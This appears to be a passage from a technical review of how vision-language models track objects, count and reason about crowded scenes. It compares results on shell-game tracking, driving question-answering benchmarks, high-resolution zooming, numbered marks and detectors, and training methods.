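Writing out the cup's path makes the task easier because the model doesn't need to name swaps or keep track of the other cups. At each step it only has to find the same cup close to where it was half a second earlier. Gemini 3 also wrote out intermediate steps in its lists of swaps, but it used rough time ranges and words such as "left", and many of the steps were wrong. Accurate tracking is therefore as important as the written format, and Molmo2 could already track accurately.

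In one of the remaining errors, a failed cup game, the path the model wrote jumped from the left of the picture to the right within half a second because the model had switched to an identical cup. With more look-alikes, as in a crowd, the model would have more chances to make this mistake, especially if the look-alikes passed close to each other.

The 91% is for the same kind of rendered video, with three objects, five swaps and one target that the prompt tells the model to track. Liu and Lee didn't include the trained model in their comparison on real cup games from the Perception Test. They point out that VET-Bench answers depend only on the final position, and that real objects overlap, blur and disappear from view. A question about what the tracked person is doing would require the model to look at the picture again.

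A list of paths for a whole crowd would also be long. At two positions per second, following twelve pedestrians for ten seconds takes about 250 positions. The densest MOT20 training video averages 195 people per frame, and following that many for the same time takes about 4,100 positions.

Two later systems apply the idea more broadly. *Tracking the Truth* (2026) converts a video into object paths once, then retrieves the relevant ones for each question. Its benchmark has 977 questions about 88 real videos, including sports and surveillance footage. *STRAND* (2026) also has a language model select the relevant paths, up to 30 entries in total. That may be too few for a question about everyone in a crowd, since ten people with three entries each would reach the limit.

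Gains may be smaller outside the shell game. ByteDance Seed reports that a setting called "Thinking with Tracking" raised Seed2.0 Pro's score on TOMATO, a test of reasoning about events in video, from 59.9% to 65.3%.

### Videos with several moving people

Pedestrians rarely look as alike as the cups do, but players on a sports team can look almost as similar. VSTAT, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built from 834 rendered and real videos, includes sports footage. Its 1,500 questions cover many kinds of change, from the pages someone turns in a book to the shots each basketball player takes. People scored 90.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 44%. The open models, including Molmo2, scored lower than a model would by always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

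In one volleyball clip, all the players wear the same uniform. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised each touch of the ball but made up a new shirt number for the player every time, even when the same person touched it repeatedly. This is the clearest published example of a model confusing identical-looking people in a real video.

When Yu and colleagues compared Gemini's written reasoning with the videos, they found that more than half of its failures came from misreading an event, such as which two cups changed places. Confusing one object with another was less common, as was updating the record wrongly after reading an event correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with more reasoning, scoring 44.4% at its low setting and 43.9% at its high one.

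VSTAT's main results show that current video models have trouble with team sports and other busy scenes. The results group questions by the type of information to track, such as a count or a location, rather than by the number of people, so they don't show whether ten players are harder to follow than four.

A model also has to find the right person before it can follow them. *QTrack* (2026), a study of tracking several objects from written requests, reports that the model followed the target reliably when the request came with a box around it in the first frame. When the request had only a description, the model had difficulty locating the target in complex scenes. Asked where "the man by the door" went, a model could thus give the wrong answer because it picked the wrong man at the start.

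Direct evidence about groups of people is still scarce. *HumanMoveVQA* (2026) tests whether models can work out a person's path and direction from video. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash struggled, particularly with counting and with combining movements over a long period, even though they never had to follow more than one person at once.

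## Driving tests with few and many road users

Cameras on a car often film a dozen or more people and vehicles at once, and the driver has to work out quickly which of them matter. The many driving benchmarks could therefore show whether vision-language models do worse with more road users in view. But researchers rarely report scores by the number of road users, and some have removed the questions with the highest counts or the most confusing scenes.

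### What the questions ask

Take the street crossing again, with twelve pedestrians in view. A driving benchmark can ask a model to

- list the road users,
- locate them, with boxes in the picture or distances in metres,
- predict how they will move,
- name the one that matters most to the driver,
- choose an action, such as braking.

A model must detect all twelve pedestrians to list them completely, but it can correctly answer "wait" after detecting just one person on the crossing.

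Driving data usually come from several cameras. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, was recorded with six cameras around the car and has object labels for two moments per second. Four of these moments make 24 pictures. The input also has to show where and when each picture was taken, so *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model from Alibaba's Qwen team, puts the camera's direction and the frame number in text before each one.

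Counting is harder when the same pedestrian can appear in two neighbouring cameras and in many frames. *CrossView* (2026) gives a language model the list of objects in a nuScenes video and has it write a counting question. In one example the list contains 15 cars, three adult pedestrians and two bicycles. The question is how many pedestrians appear, and the answer is three, however many images each one is in. The instructions discourage asking about cars every time, and the first two worked examples ask about object types with only three or four members. A busy scene can therefore produce a question about only a few objects.

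### Counting from a perfect list in nuScenes-QA

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *NuScenes-QA*, a set of 459,941 questions about 34,149 moments from the nuScenes recordings. They turned the recordings' labels into scene graphs and used these to fill in 66 question templates. They defined relations such as "front left" by dividing the space around each object into six sectors of 60 degrees. The sectors follow the direction of the recording car, so "to the front left of the stopped bus" doesn't depend on which way the bus is facing.

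In each system tested, a detector found the objects, and a second network read the question and picked an answer from a fixed list. These systems were not general-purpose assistants. All the results in the table come from systems with the same answering network. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| What the answering network received | Counting questions | All questions |
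| --- | --- | --- |
| The question only | 17.2% | 53.4% |
| Objects detected with cameras | 20.4% | 57.9% |
| Objects detected with cameras and lidar | 22.2% | 60.4% |
| The correct list of objects | 46.2% | 84.3% |

With a correct list of objects, the network got twice as many counting questions right, so detection errors must have caused many of the failures. But it still got more than half of the questions wrong, so it also had trouble counting, which a few lines of code could have done perfectly from the same list. A different answering network did better with the correct list, scoring 57.5% on counting questions and 76.8% on those that involved no relation between objects.

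Qian and colleagues report results by question type and by whether the question involves a relation, but not by the number of road users. To keep the answers balanced, they also removed every counting question with an answer above ten, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models can count a large crowd.

*City-VLM* (2025) raised the overall score slightly, to 61.6%, but still had difficulty with counting. The paper attributes this difficulty to its model writing answers one token at a time. That can't be the whole reason, because the 2023 systems picked their answers from a list and also counted badly.

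### DriveLM, DriveBench and answers without pictures

DriveLM, another set of questions built on nuScenes, covers perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of its multiple-choice questions about where the car would go next. They built a more balanced benchmark, DriveBench, from DriveLM and tested 12 models on normal images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog or motion blur, and completely black images.

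The table shows accuracy on the perception questions, which ask how a particular road user is moving and give three answer options. People scored 93.3% with normal pictures.

| | Normal pictures | Black pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did as well with black pictures as with normal ones. The questions name the camera and give the object's coordinates, and Xie and colleagues suggest that models guess the movement from these. With black pictures, Qwen2-VL-72B fell below the chance level of 33%, perhaps because it declined to answer, which would be the right response. Its 60% with normal pictures is therefore better evidence of perception than GPT-4o's 59%.

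Crowding comes up in the study as a problem with the questions. DriveLM identifies objects by their pixel positions, which may be only about ten pixels apart in each direction when two vehicles overlap. GPT-4o failed to locate the right vehicle in such cases. The researchers dropped questions that were especially hard for current models and favoured those that GPT-4o could interpret, which probably removed many overlapping vehicles from the benchmark. The main results are divided by task and by type of damage. A newer benchmark, USB, includes occlusion among its 20 kinds of disturbance, according to *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

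### WaymoQA and the newest scores

*WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) focuses on dangerous driving moments recorded with eight cameras. Some of its 35,000 questions are about a second danger created by responding to the first. For example, a car that crosses the centre line to get round a parked motorcycle may meet oncoming traffic.

GPT-5.2 correctly answered 67.4% of the questions about images and 72.6% of those about videos, compared with about 96% for people. Random guessing would score 25%. On videos, GPT-5.2 scored 79.1% for ordinary scenes and 61.6% for dangerous ones, but dangerous scenes aren't necessarily more crowded.

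The dataset's traffic-density labels could have helped show how accuracy changes as roads get busier, but only 0.1% of the questions, about 35 of 35,000, are about heavy traffic. Another 78.4% are about light traffic, 17.4% about moderate traffic and 4.0% about empty roads. Yu and colleagues report that accuracy varied with conditions such as traffic density, but even if all 35 heavy-traffic questions were test questions, a score near 50% on them would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points.

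In a comparison of camera views, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 62.3% with images from the front camera alone and 65.4% with images from all eight cameras. The extra views would have shown more road users, but the questions stayed the same, so the number of entities in each question did not change.

For one group of questions, the researchers gave credit only if a model got both the first and second dangers right. GPT-5.2 scored 67.8% on single questions and 60.9% on pairs, a drop the researchers attribute to difficulty keeping the two stages consistent. If its errors had been independent, it would have scored about 46% on pairs, so its mistakes must have clustered in the same scenes.

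*Qwen-Drive-1.0* compares 13 models on five public driving benchmarks and several other tests. One of the five, LingoQA, has open-ended questions, and another AI model scores the answers. The paper's comparison table also shows how often models named the key objects behind a driving decision and how they did on CountQA, a general counting test.

| | LingoQA | WaymoQA, images | Naming the key objects | CountQA |
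| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 77.8% | 74.5% | 65.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.4% | 67.1% | 8.9% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0% | 68.8% | 12.9% | 39.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 58.8% | 48.4% | 18.3% | 26.7% |

Qwen-Drive-1.0 is Qwen3.5-4B with further training on driving. The training improved its results on these driving benchmarks but lowered its counting score by four points. Its large lead in naming key objects comes partly from training on similar examples, and some of the other models failed to follow the required answer format.

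The Qwen team chose benchmarks that avoid questions it considers too detailed, such as the exact number of surrounding pedestrians. This is reasonable, since a driver rarely needs the number, but it means a model can have a high average on these tests and still perform poorly on crowds.

Scores have continued to rise. In *Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026), Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 77.2% of 5,519 questions about several camera views without driving-specific training, and Gemma 4 12B answered 73.8%.

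Models make more errors on tests that ask for counts. In *RoadscapesQA* (2026), which covers Indian roads, Phi-3.5 gave the exact number for 66.7% of the counting questions and GPT-4o mini for 62.8%. Models missed objects in complex scenes and counted partly hidden ones twice, but the paper gives no rates for either error.

*Answer with Evidence* (2026), a study of roadside cameras, shows that a model can closely match the wording of reference answers and still count poorly. InternVL3.5-8B scored 89.4 out of 100 for wording similarity but only 30.3 for count accuracy. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained for the task counted far better, scoring 72.7, but its wording score was only slightly higher, at 92.7.

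None of these question-answering tests isolates the effect of crowding, because none compares sparse and crowded streets while keeping the questions and the size of the road users the same.

### DriveSim: reading frames and connecting them

In *Probing Multimodal LLMs as World Models for Driving*, Sreeram, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six models on short sequences of frames. They filmed real roads around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and made more videos with DriveSim, a simulator built on nuScenes data. Each model saw a grid of three, six or nine frames taken half a second apart and had to choose between two answers.

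| | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Claude 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the car moving forward or backward? | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Is it speeding up or slowing down? | 48% | 56% | 48% |
| Is it turning left or right? | 63% | 54% | 51% |
| Is another vehicle speeding? | 74% | 53% | 53% |
| Is traffic slowing the car? | 77% | 63% | 53% |

Each question used only 40 separate videos, so a score has to be above about 65% to be clearly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored above that on the two questions about other vehicles, but no model did on the questions about the car's own motion.

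The researchers conclude that the models read individual images very well but can't combine them into a coherent account. One of their examples suggests a different problem. As the car reversed away from a barrier, GPT-4V correctly described the barrier getting further away from frame to frame, then answered that the car was moving forward. It had connected the frames, but an assumption that cars drive forward seems to have overridden the evidence in them. GPT-4V answered "forward" for every video. The models also had trouble with a single-image task, in which none scored above 45% at choosing the best of three paths drawn on a picture.

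The simulated traffic had four levels: no other vehicle in the lane, one vehicle moving fast enough not to hold the car up, many vehicles moving slowly, and many hardly moving. GPT-4o scored 73% on these videos. This doesn't show that it can follow many vehicles, because only the two higher levels have many vehicles in the lane, so a model can get the answer by detecting a crowd of cars in a single frame.

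In one case, an additional road user helped. GPT-4V missed a speeding car but recognised it after the researchers added another car travelling at the same speed as the camera. The extra car probably gave the model something to compare it with.

Later models still had trouble with motion. Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, tested more than 25 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with seven questions about short driving sequences. The best, Qwen-VL-Max, averaged 57%. F1 scores were 0.61 to 0.90 for detecting traffic lights but only 0.07 to 0.25 for recognising acceleration. Accuracy improved by about 31% when models were given three or four frames instead of one, but adding more frames did not improve it further.

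People found these questions hard too. Those who watched animations scored 62% to 65%, and their F1 scores for acceleration were 0.27 to 0.40. Two of the three people who saw the same still grids as the models scored 54% and 57%. The third person's results are identical in every column to those of someone who watched animations, so that row may be a copying error. The answer key comes from written captions, not from the car's sensors, and probably contains mistakes. Six of the seven questions are about the car itself, the road or traffic lights, and the seventh is whether the car is following another vehicle, so the study has little bearing on crowds.

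GPT-5.2 scored 72.6% on the WaymoQA videos, which suggests that newer models use video sequences better, but it scored only 49.0% on questions about when something happened in a dangerous scene. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% on surround-view videos. However, driving questions seldom require a model to follow one of several identical objects, a task at which every general-purpose model failed in VET-Bench.

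### Detectors and trackers also lose people

Specialised systems also have difficulty with crowds, mainly because people block one another from view. The detector supplied with MOT20 missed almost half the pedestrians in one video. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of trackers, however, identity scores were only slightly lower for dense crowds than for sparser streets, but far lower for small groups of similar-looking dancers.

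Occlusion can matter more to a driver than these averages suggest. A simple tracker assumes steady movement, so if a pedestrian stops behind a parked van, the predicted position may be several metres off. When the pedestrian then steps into the road, the tracker may treat them as someone new, with no past movement from which to predict their next step.

Detecting objects from a moving car also requires judging their distance. On nuScenes, the detection part of *Qwen-Drive-1.0* has a mean average precision of 44.0, compared with 41.9 for the best dedicated detector tested against it. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. It is averaged over seven kinds of object and four distance tolerances, from half a metre to four metres. Because it combines easy and hard objects, it doesn't show how much worse detection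 is for a pedestrian in a group.

### The model's place in a driving system

A modular driving system uses separate software for perception, prediction, planning and control. An end-to-end system uses a network that turns sensor data directly into a path or control commands. In *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) credit modular software for the progress behind driverless taxi services such as Waymo's, which provided 250,000 rides a week in 2025. The vision-language models in this section are mostly research systems or general assistants, and their scores don't show how well the driverless cars now in service perform.

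A general-purpose assistant would be a poor choice as a car's only means of perception for its speed alone. In Brusnicki and colleagues' tests, models took an average of 1.6 to 7.1 seconds per query, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 to 99 metres. Smaller models built for driving can be much faster. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists one that processes 16.3 frames per second, so the same car would travel less than a metre per frame.

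Brusnicki and colleagues recommend using vision-language models to complement conventional computer vision rather than replace it, for instance by checking another system's output or analysing recordings after an incident. When a detector runs alongside the model, it can still detect a pedestrian whom the model leaves out of its description.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* adds two parts to a vision-language model. One produces 3D boxes for surrounding objects and a map of the road, and the other plans the car's path as 50 positions over the next five seconds. The planner uses the language model's internal representations of the pictures, so it doesn't depend on a written list of pedestrians. It can also take a written reason for a manoeuvre as input.

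When the team trained only the added detection part on both of their datasets and left the original model unchanged, precision on nuScenes was 33.5. Training the whole model together for 3D perception raised it to 44.0. The original model could already describe street scenes, but its representations did not make it easy to tell where things were in space.

### Why a good score doesn't mean few collisions

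Neither partial-credit nor all-correct scoring separates dangerous errors from harmless ones. Suppose twelve pedestrians are near a crossing and one steps into the road. With partial credit, a model that reports the other eleven correctly scores 92%, though it has missed the only person the car might hit. A model that misses only someone walking away on the far pavement also scores 92%, though its mistake is harmless. All-correct scoring gives both models zero.

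Some output formats can't reveal the dangerous error of missing some of the road users in a scene. In examples from *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), a model marks each type of road user as present or absent and then decides whether to drive on. "Pedestrian: true" is correct whether the model has seen one of the pedestrians or all of them. Black areas covered part of the picture, and the model decided not to proceed in one case and was uncertain in another. Both answers are sensible, but they don't show which road users the model had noticed.

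Rare events have little effect on an average score. If pedestrians step out in 10 of 1,000 test questions, a model that always predicts they will stay on the pavement scores 99%. False alarms also matter, because a car that brakes for every pedestrian near the kerb may cause a rear-end collision. *Structured Labeling Enables Faster Vision-Language Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that its model tended to make conservative decisions.

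A car also sees the same scene in many frames. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in five frames in a row is one in 100,000. If the misses happen because a parked van blocks the view, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Question-answering accuracy on single pictures doesn't distinguish between these cases or measure how long a model takes to answer.

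Tests of planned paths come closer to driving. In an open-loop test, a system plans a path through recorded traffic, and researchers compare it with the path the human driver took. The 2025 survey cites an average error of 0.69 metres and a collision rate of 0.12 for UniAD, which doesn't use language, and 0.31 metres and 0.09 for Drive-R1, which does. Drive-R1's error is 55% lower but its collision rate is only 25% lower, so closer agreement with the human driver didn't reduce collisions in proportion. The recorded road users can't react to the car, which limits what the collision rate means.

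In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator, and its decisions affect what happens next. *AppleVLM* (2026) uses three common measures: the share of the route completed, a score for infractions such as collisions and running red lights, and an overall driving score. It adds a stricter measure that counts only the distance driven before the first infraction.

Training that improves a model's answers has so far brought modest gains in such tests. Training on WaymoQA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on image questions from 62.4% to 72.9%. When Yu and colleagues added the same training data to a driving system, the number of routes it completed successfully rose from one to two, both on a set of 12 randomly chosen routes and on a set of 16 dangerous ones. Its driving score also rose by about six points on each set, but with so few routes the improvement is uncertain.

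Closed-loop tests also provide the clearest comparison by traffic density. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the comparison system ChatScene-PPO completed 90% of its routes on empty simulated roads and 20% in dense traffic. DriveVLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model, completed 70% on empty roads, and the paper reports that its safety advantage over other systems grew as traffic became denser. ChatScene-PPO could do worse in dense traffic even if it detected every vehicle perfectly, because there are more vehicles to hit and there is less room to drive.

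## What improves results on crowded scenes

A remedy for errors on crowded scenes supplies something the model may have lacked, so its effect is a clue to what caused the errors. If a sharper image corrects the answers, the model was missing detail. If numbering the pedestrians corrects the answers, the model was mixing them up. If the model still answers wrongly when everything is clearly visible, the fault lies in how it uses the visual information. These clues are rarely conclusive, because most remedies change several things at once. For instance, cropping an image enlarges an object but also removes its neighbours.

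### More pixels

Models with a fixed input size can take in a large picture by tiling. They cut it into pieces, encode each piece separately and pass all the visual tokens to the language model, usually with a small version of the whole picture. For example, if a model turns each 448 × 448 view into 256 tokens, fitting a photograph of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels into a single view would shrink a pedestrian 40 pixels wide to less than 5 pixels. Forty-five tiles would keep the pedestrian at 40 pixels but use 11,520 tokens. Cutting a picture can also split an object. In an example from *Retrieval-Augmented Perception* (2025), the text "08-26" lay on the boundary between two crops, and one search method kept only part of it.

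Models that accept pictures at their original resolution don't have to cut them up, but they also need more tokens as the picture's area grows. Qwen3.5 makes one token from each patch of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 45-megapixel photograph would take about 44,000 tokens. A model that zooms first receives a small version of the picture, then writes the coordinates of a region and receives that region, cropped from the original, as a new image. It can repeat this several times before it answers.

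Many questions can be answered without the full-size image. *VisionThink* (2025) trained a model to start with a quarter-size image and request the full-size one only when necessary. On the common benchmarks MME and DocVQA, the model answered at least 70% of the questions from the smaller image.

*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much resolution and zooming help when the answer depends on a tiny object. The test has 762 questions about photographs of 24 to 108 megapixels, each in three versions that differ in one detail. In one set, a woman on a street holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all three versions, so it can't succeed by naming the most likely object.

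The table shows the share of sets that Qwen3.5-9B solved, along with results for ViRA-9B, the same model after further training. The budget limits the size of every image the model receives, including crops. The token figures cover all three versions and include text.

| | 1 megapixel | 4 megapixels | 16.8 megapixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no zooming | 2.2% (4,000 tokens) | 7.0% (12,000) | 12.2% (49,000) |
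| Qwen3.5-9B with zooming | 26.2% (22,000) | 34.4% (45,000) | 34.6% (136,000) |
| ViRA-9B with zooming | 46.9% (16,000) | 57.5% (44,000) | 63.3% (147,000) |

Qwen3.5-9B did better with each increase in resolution, so missing detail was part of its problem. But with zooming, it scored more than twice as high at 1 megapixel as it did at 16.8 megapixels without zooming, and it used less than half the tokens. The crops come from the original photograph, so they can show more detail than the largest input, and they leave out most of the scene.

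Higher resolution can also worsen results. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, using a zoom tool, solved 56% of the sets at 4 megapixels but 27% at its maximum of 30.7 megapixels. Its token use rose from 70,000 to 723,000 per set.

Only 95 of the 762 questions involve several objects, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can find and read one small thing in a large scene. Higher resolution raises scores much less on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which includes questions about groups of pedestrians and vehicles. Qwen3.5-9B scored 52.8% on it at 1 megapixel, 55.5% at full resolution and 57.5% at full resolution with zooming.

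*Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a zoom tool made little or no difference on the full English version of MME-RealWorld. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.0% with and without it, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 63.5% to 65.4%. The same tool raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on HR-Bench 8K, which uses very large images, from 74.6% to 78.0%. The MME-RealWorld figures are overall scores, so the tool could still have helped on the driving questions.

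In VisualOverload, Gavrikov and colleagues found that models designed for high resolution also did significantly worse on crowded paintings than ordinary models of the same size. They think the main reason is that the specialised models build on older language and vision components, while most ordinary models now have their own ways of handling large pictures. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of resolution itself.

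### Zooming in on one object and on several

To answer a question about several objects, a model may need several crops and has to keep track of where each one came from. *Retrieval-Augmented Perception* gives examples of search methods that failed to do this, including one that ignored the relative positions of its crops and another that returned a single crop matching the word "chair" when the question involved more than one object. *CVSearch* (2026) searches three levels of progressively smaller crops when a question involves several objects, and two levels when it involves one.

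HR-Bench scores these questions separately. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) trained three models to zoom, rewarding them for right answers and for crops that contained the necessary evidence. The table shows their accuracy on HR-Bench 4K before and after training, and the share of errors that training removed.

| | One object | Errors removed | Several objects | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
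| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.5% → 87.8% | 61% | 55.3% → 60.3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 79.3% → 90.5% | 54% | 52.8% → 66.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.5% → 95.8% | 44% | 70.3% → 75.3% | 17% |

Better zooming removed about half of the errors on questions about one object, but less than a third on questions about several. The pattern was the same on the 8K version. This suggests that models more often fail on questions about several objects even when they see the right region, perhaps because they also have to compare the objects.

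A simpler form of the training, with no reward for good crops, seems to have left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's multi-object score unchanged at 55.0%. But its three HR-Bench 4K scores are identical to those printed for Qwen3-VL-2B, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

Models still make many counting errors even when the image is cropped to the region that contains the answer. Wei and colleagues built ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions, each paired with such a crop. They tested eight models on the whole picture and then on the crop alone. The table shows the average scores for each type of question.

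| | Counting | Text | Colour | Structure | Material | Identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 36.8% | 61.4% | 50.6% | 53.4% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Crop | 55.9% | 79.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Errors removed | 30% | 47% | 44% | 54% | 51% | 47% |

The models still miscounted 44% of the time when given an enlarged crop of the right region, so failure to find the objects can't explain those errors. Some objects may still have been too small or too tightly packed to separate, but the crop made the other types of question much easier.

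### Whether models use what they zoom in on

A model can zoom in on the right object and still misidentify it. Given a picture of a woman holding up a TV remote, an older zooming model called DeepEyes cropped the picture to show the whole remote, then wrote that the crop confirmed it was a smartphone. When Lin and colleagues gave DeepEyes the same crop in a new conversation, it correctly answered "TV remote". The crop had enough detail, so DeepEyes probably made the mistake because it associates holding something up with taking pictures on a phone.

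In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models choose a region to zoom in on, then replaced the crop with one that didn't contain the target. DeepEyes still reported the target as present in 98.8% of these crops, and a similar model, PixelReasoner, did so in 56.9%. A third model, CodeV, made the opposite mistake and reported the target as absent in 87.9% of the crops that did contain it. All three zoomed on more than 94% of the questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most 3 points.

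In *ViRA*, by contrast, zooming raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by more than 20 points at most budgets. *ViRA*'s questions are about objects too small to read without zooming, and a model can't solve a whole set of questions by guessing.

Training a model to zoom may improve it for reasons unrelated to zooming. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with a zoom tool and tested them repeatedly with and without it. By their measure, changes that also appeared without the tool made up 70% of the total change for one model and 78% for the other. They also trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B without any tool. When both versions answered without zooming, their final accuracy was almost the same, at 67.8% for the version trained without the tool and 68.1% for the version trained with it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?*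 (2026) likewise found little evidence that tools consistently let two trained agents solve more problems.

Ma and colleagues also inspected 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got wrong after zooming. It had cropped the wrong region in 52 cases. In another 37, the crop contained enough evidence to answer correctly, and in the last 10 the object remained too small or unclear. They also sampled 100 questions that the model got wrong without zooming, and judged that it should have zoomed in 82.

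*Learning Where to Look* reports that about 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on V*, a test of finding small objects, came from looking in the wrong place. The percentage is imprecise because it rests on only 23 errors, roughly 17 of which were of this kind. Both studies suggest that models often fail before they get a clear view of the object, but a clear view doesn't guarantee the right answer.

### Marks, pointing and detectors

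Numbered marks help a model tell people apart. A person or a program draws a numbered box around each pedestrian, so the question can refer to "number 7" instead of "the woman to the left of the man in the hat". With pointing, the model itself writes each object's coordinates before it answers, or the object's path if it is moving. In a detector-assisted system, separate software finds the objects and gives the model their boxes, either drawn on the picture or as a written list.

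Zhao and colleagues use marks to check whether their training questions are ambiguous. The program SAM 3 finds the objects near the target, and a vision-language model receives them in numbered boxes and selects every one that fits the question. If it doesn't select exactly the intended object, it rewrites the question. The researchers discard questions that remain ambiguous.

Marking the target helped models answer questions about MIMO-Bench's dense crowds, but results for counting are less consistent. When Hou and colleagues told models to box and label each object before counting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted rendered solids more accurately, but GPT-5 did not. The same instruction made no significant difference for any of the three models on the hardest photographs. A list also helps only if the model can complete it accurately, and Qwen3-VL-32B sometimes failed to do so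 with Jia and colleagues' tagging tool.

General-purpose models can now draw boxes fairly well without a separate detector. In Roboflow's November 2026 results, GPT-6.1 Terra had the best object detection score, 84.7 out of 100, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.5. But GPT-6.1 Terra scored 80.2% on counting, ten points lower than Gemini. Another model had the same counting score with a detection score of only 57.1. Good boxes seem to be neither necessary nor sufficient for good counting, although the pictures in the two tasks may differ.

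A separate detector can miss people. If it finds each of twelve pedestrians 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all twelve only 54% of the time, so a count based on its detections will be wrong almost half the time. A question about one pedestrian, such as a man in a hat, is much safer because the detector will miss him only 5% of the time. At the 55% detection rate from one MOT20 video, the detector would find six or seven of the twelve on average.

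A model that receives the picture as well as the list could detect that a person is missing from the list, but it may not compare the two. DeepEyes accepted almost every wrong crop, and a model that relies this heavily on supplied evidence might also accept an incomplete list. These are different mistakes, so the crop test is only indirect evidence.

The answering network in NuScenes-QA miscounted more than half the time, even when it had a complete and correct list of the objects in the scene.

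### One question for each person

A model can answer a separate question about each of twelve pedestrians instead of describing them all at once. If its accuracy per person rises, describing them together was part of the problem. If it doesn't, the model has trouble with the individual pedestrians.

In Chen and colleagues' 2024 test with five marked objects, most of the open models did better when asked about each object separately, but GPT-4o did not. LLaVA-34B's accuracy per object rose from 29% to 52%. If its errors were independent, its chance of naming all five objects correctly would rise from 0.2% to only 3.8%.

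The amount of computation depends on the image sent with each question. A frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels takes about 2,000 visual tokens in Qwen3.5. Sending it twelve times takes about 24,000, and sending it once for each of 195 people takes about 395,000. Software can avoid much of this computation by storing the processed frame and reusing it. A crop of 256 × 256 pixels takes only 64 tokens, but it may leave out relevant objects, such as the car that a pedestrian is waiting for.

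Separate answers can also describe the same person twice. If "the woman by the bin" and "the woman outside the shop" are the same person, twelve answers would cover only eleven people. Marking each person in the image with a number prevents this.

Comparisons are harder to reconcile. Suppose a model judges that Ana is nearer to the car than Ben, Ben is nearer than Carl, and Carl is nearer than Ana. At least one answer must be wrong, but the answers alone don't show which. If each comparison is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, 27% of groups of three people will have at least one wrong comparison, but only 9% will have a contradiction, so a consistency check would miss two thirds of the groups with mistakes.

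Gavrikov and colleagues paired yes-or-no questions with their opposites, such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?", and found that models frequently gave incompatible answers, especially to complex questions. Showing a model its earlier answers might reduce contradictions, but it can also lead the model to wrongly repeat them, as happened in Chen and colleagues' test.

### Training on small details and on counting

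If training improves a model's results on the same input, the input already contained enough information for those results, and the model wasn't using it well before.

Wei and colleagues had large models write questions and answers about small crops of pictures. They drew a box around the same region in the full picture and trained smaller models to answer the question from that picture. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 82.0% on HR-Bench 8K without boxes or zooming. The untrained model had scored 74.6% without a zoom tool and 78.0% with one. The trained models also answered about ten times faster than models that zoom.

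The gains in counting were smaller. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on CountQA, a separate counting test, rose from 29.0% to 32.4%. A version trained on 10,000 questions instead of 74,000 scored 34.0%, so more training data didn't help. Training the same model on each of five other datasets gave CountQA scores from 23.5% to 31.0%, three of them below the original 29.0%. The counting score on ZoomBench rose more, from 29.9% to 40.7%, but that benchmark was made by the same process as the training questions.

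Drawing boxes on the training pictures seems to have been important. In a comparison with 10,000 questions, the model scored 34.0% on CountQA after training with drawn boxes, 31.5% when the questions gave the coordinates as text, and 28.3% with neither. The boxes showed which objects each question was about, which may have helped the model learn to connect the question to the right region.

Lin and colleagues designed their training to discourage answers based on expectation. The model makes several attempts at each version of a picture, and each attempt receives the training signal

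(1 + λw)(c − c̄).

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c̄ is the average of c over the other attempts at the same version. The weight w is the product of the success rates on the other versions, and λ is 0.5. A positive signal makes an answer more likely in future.

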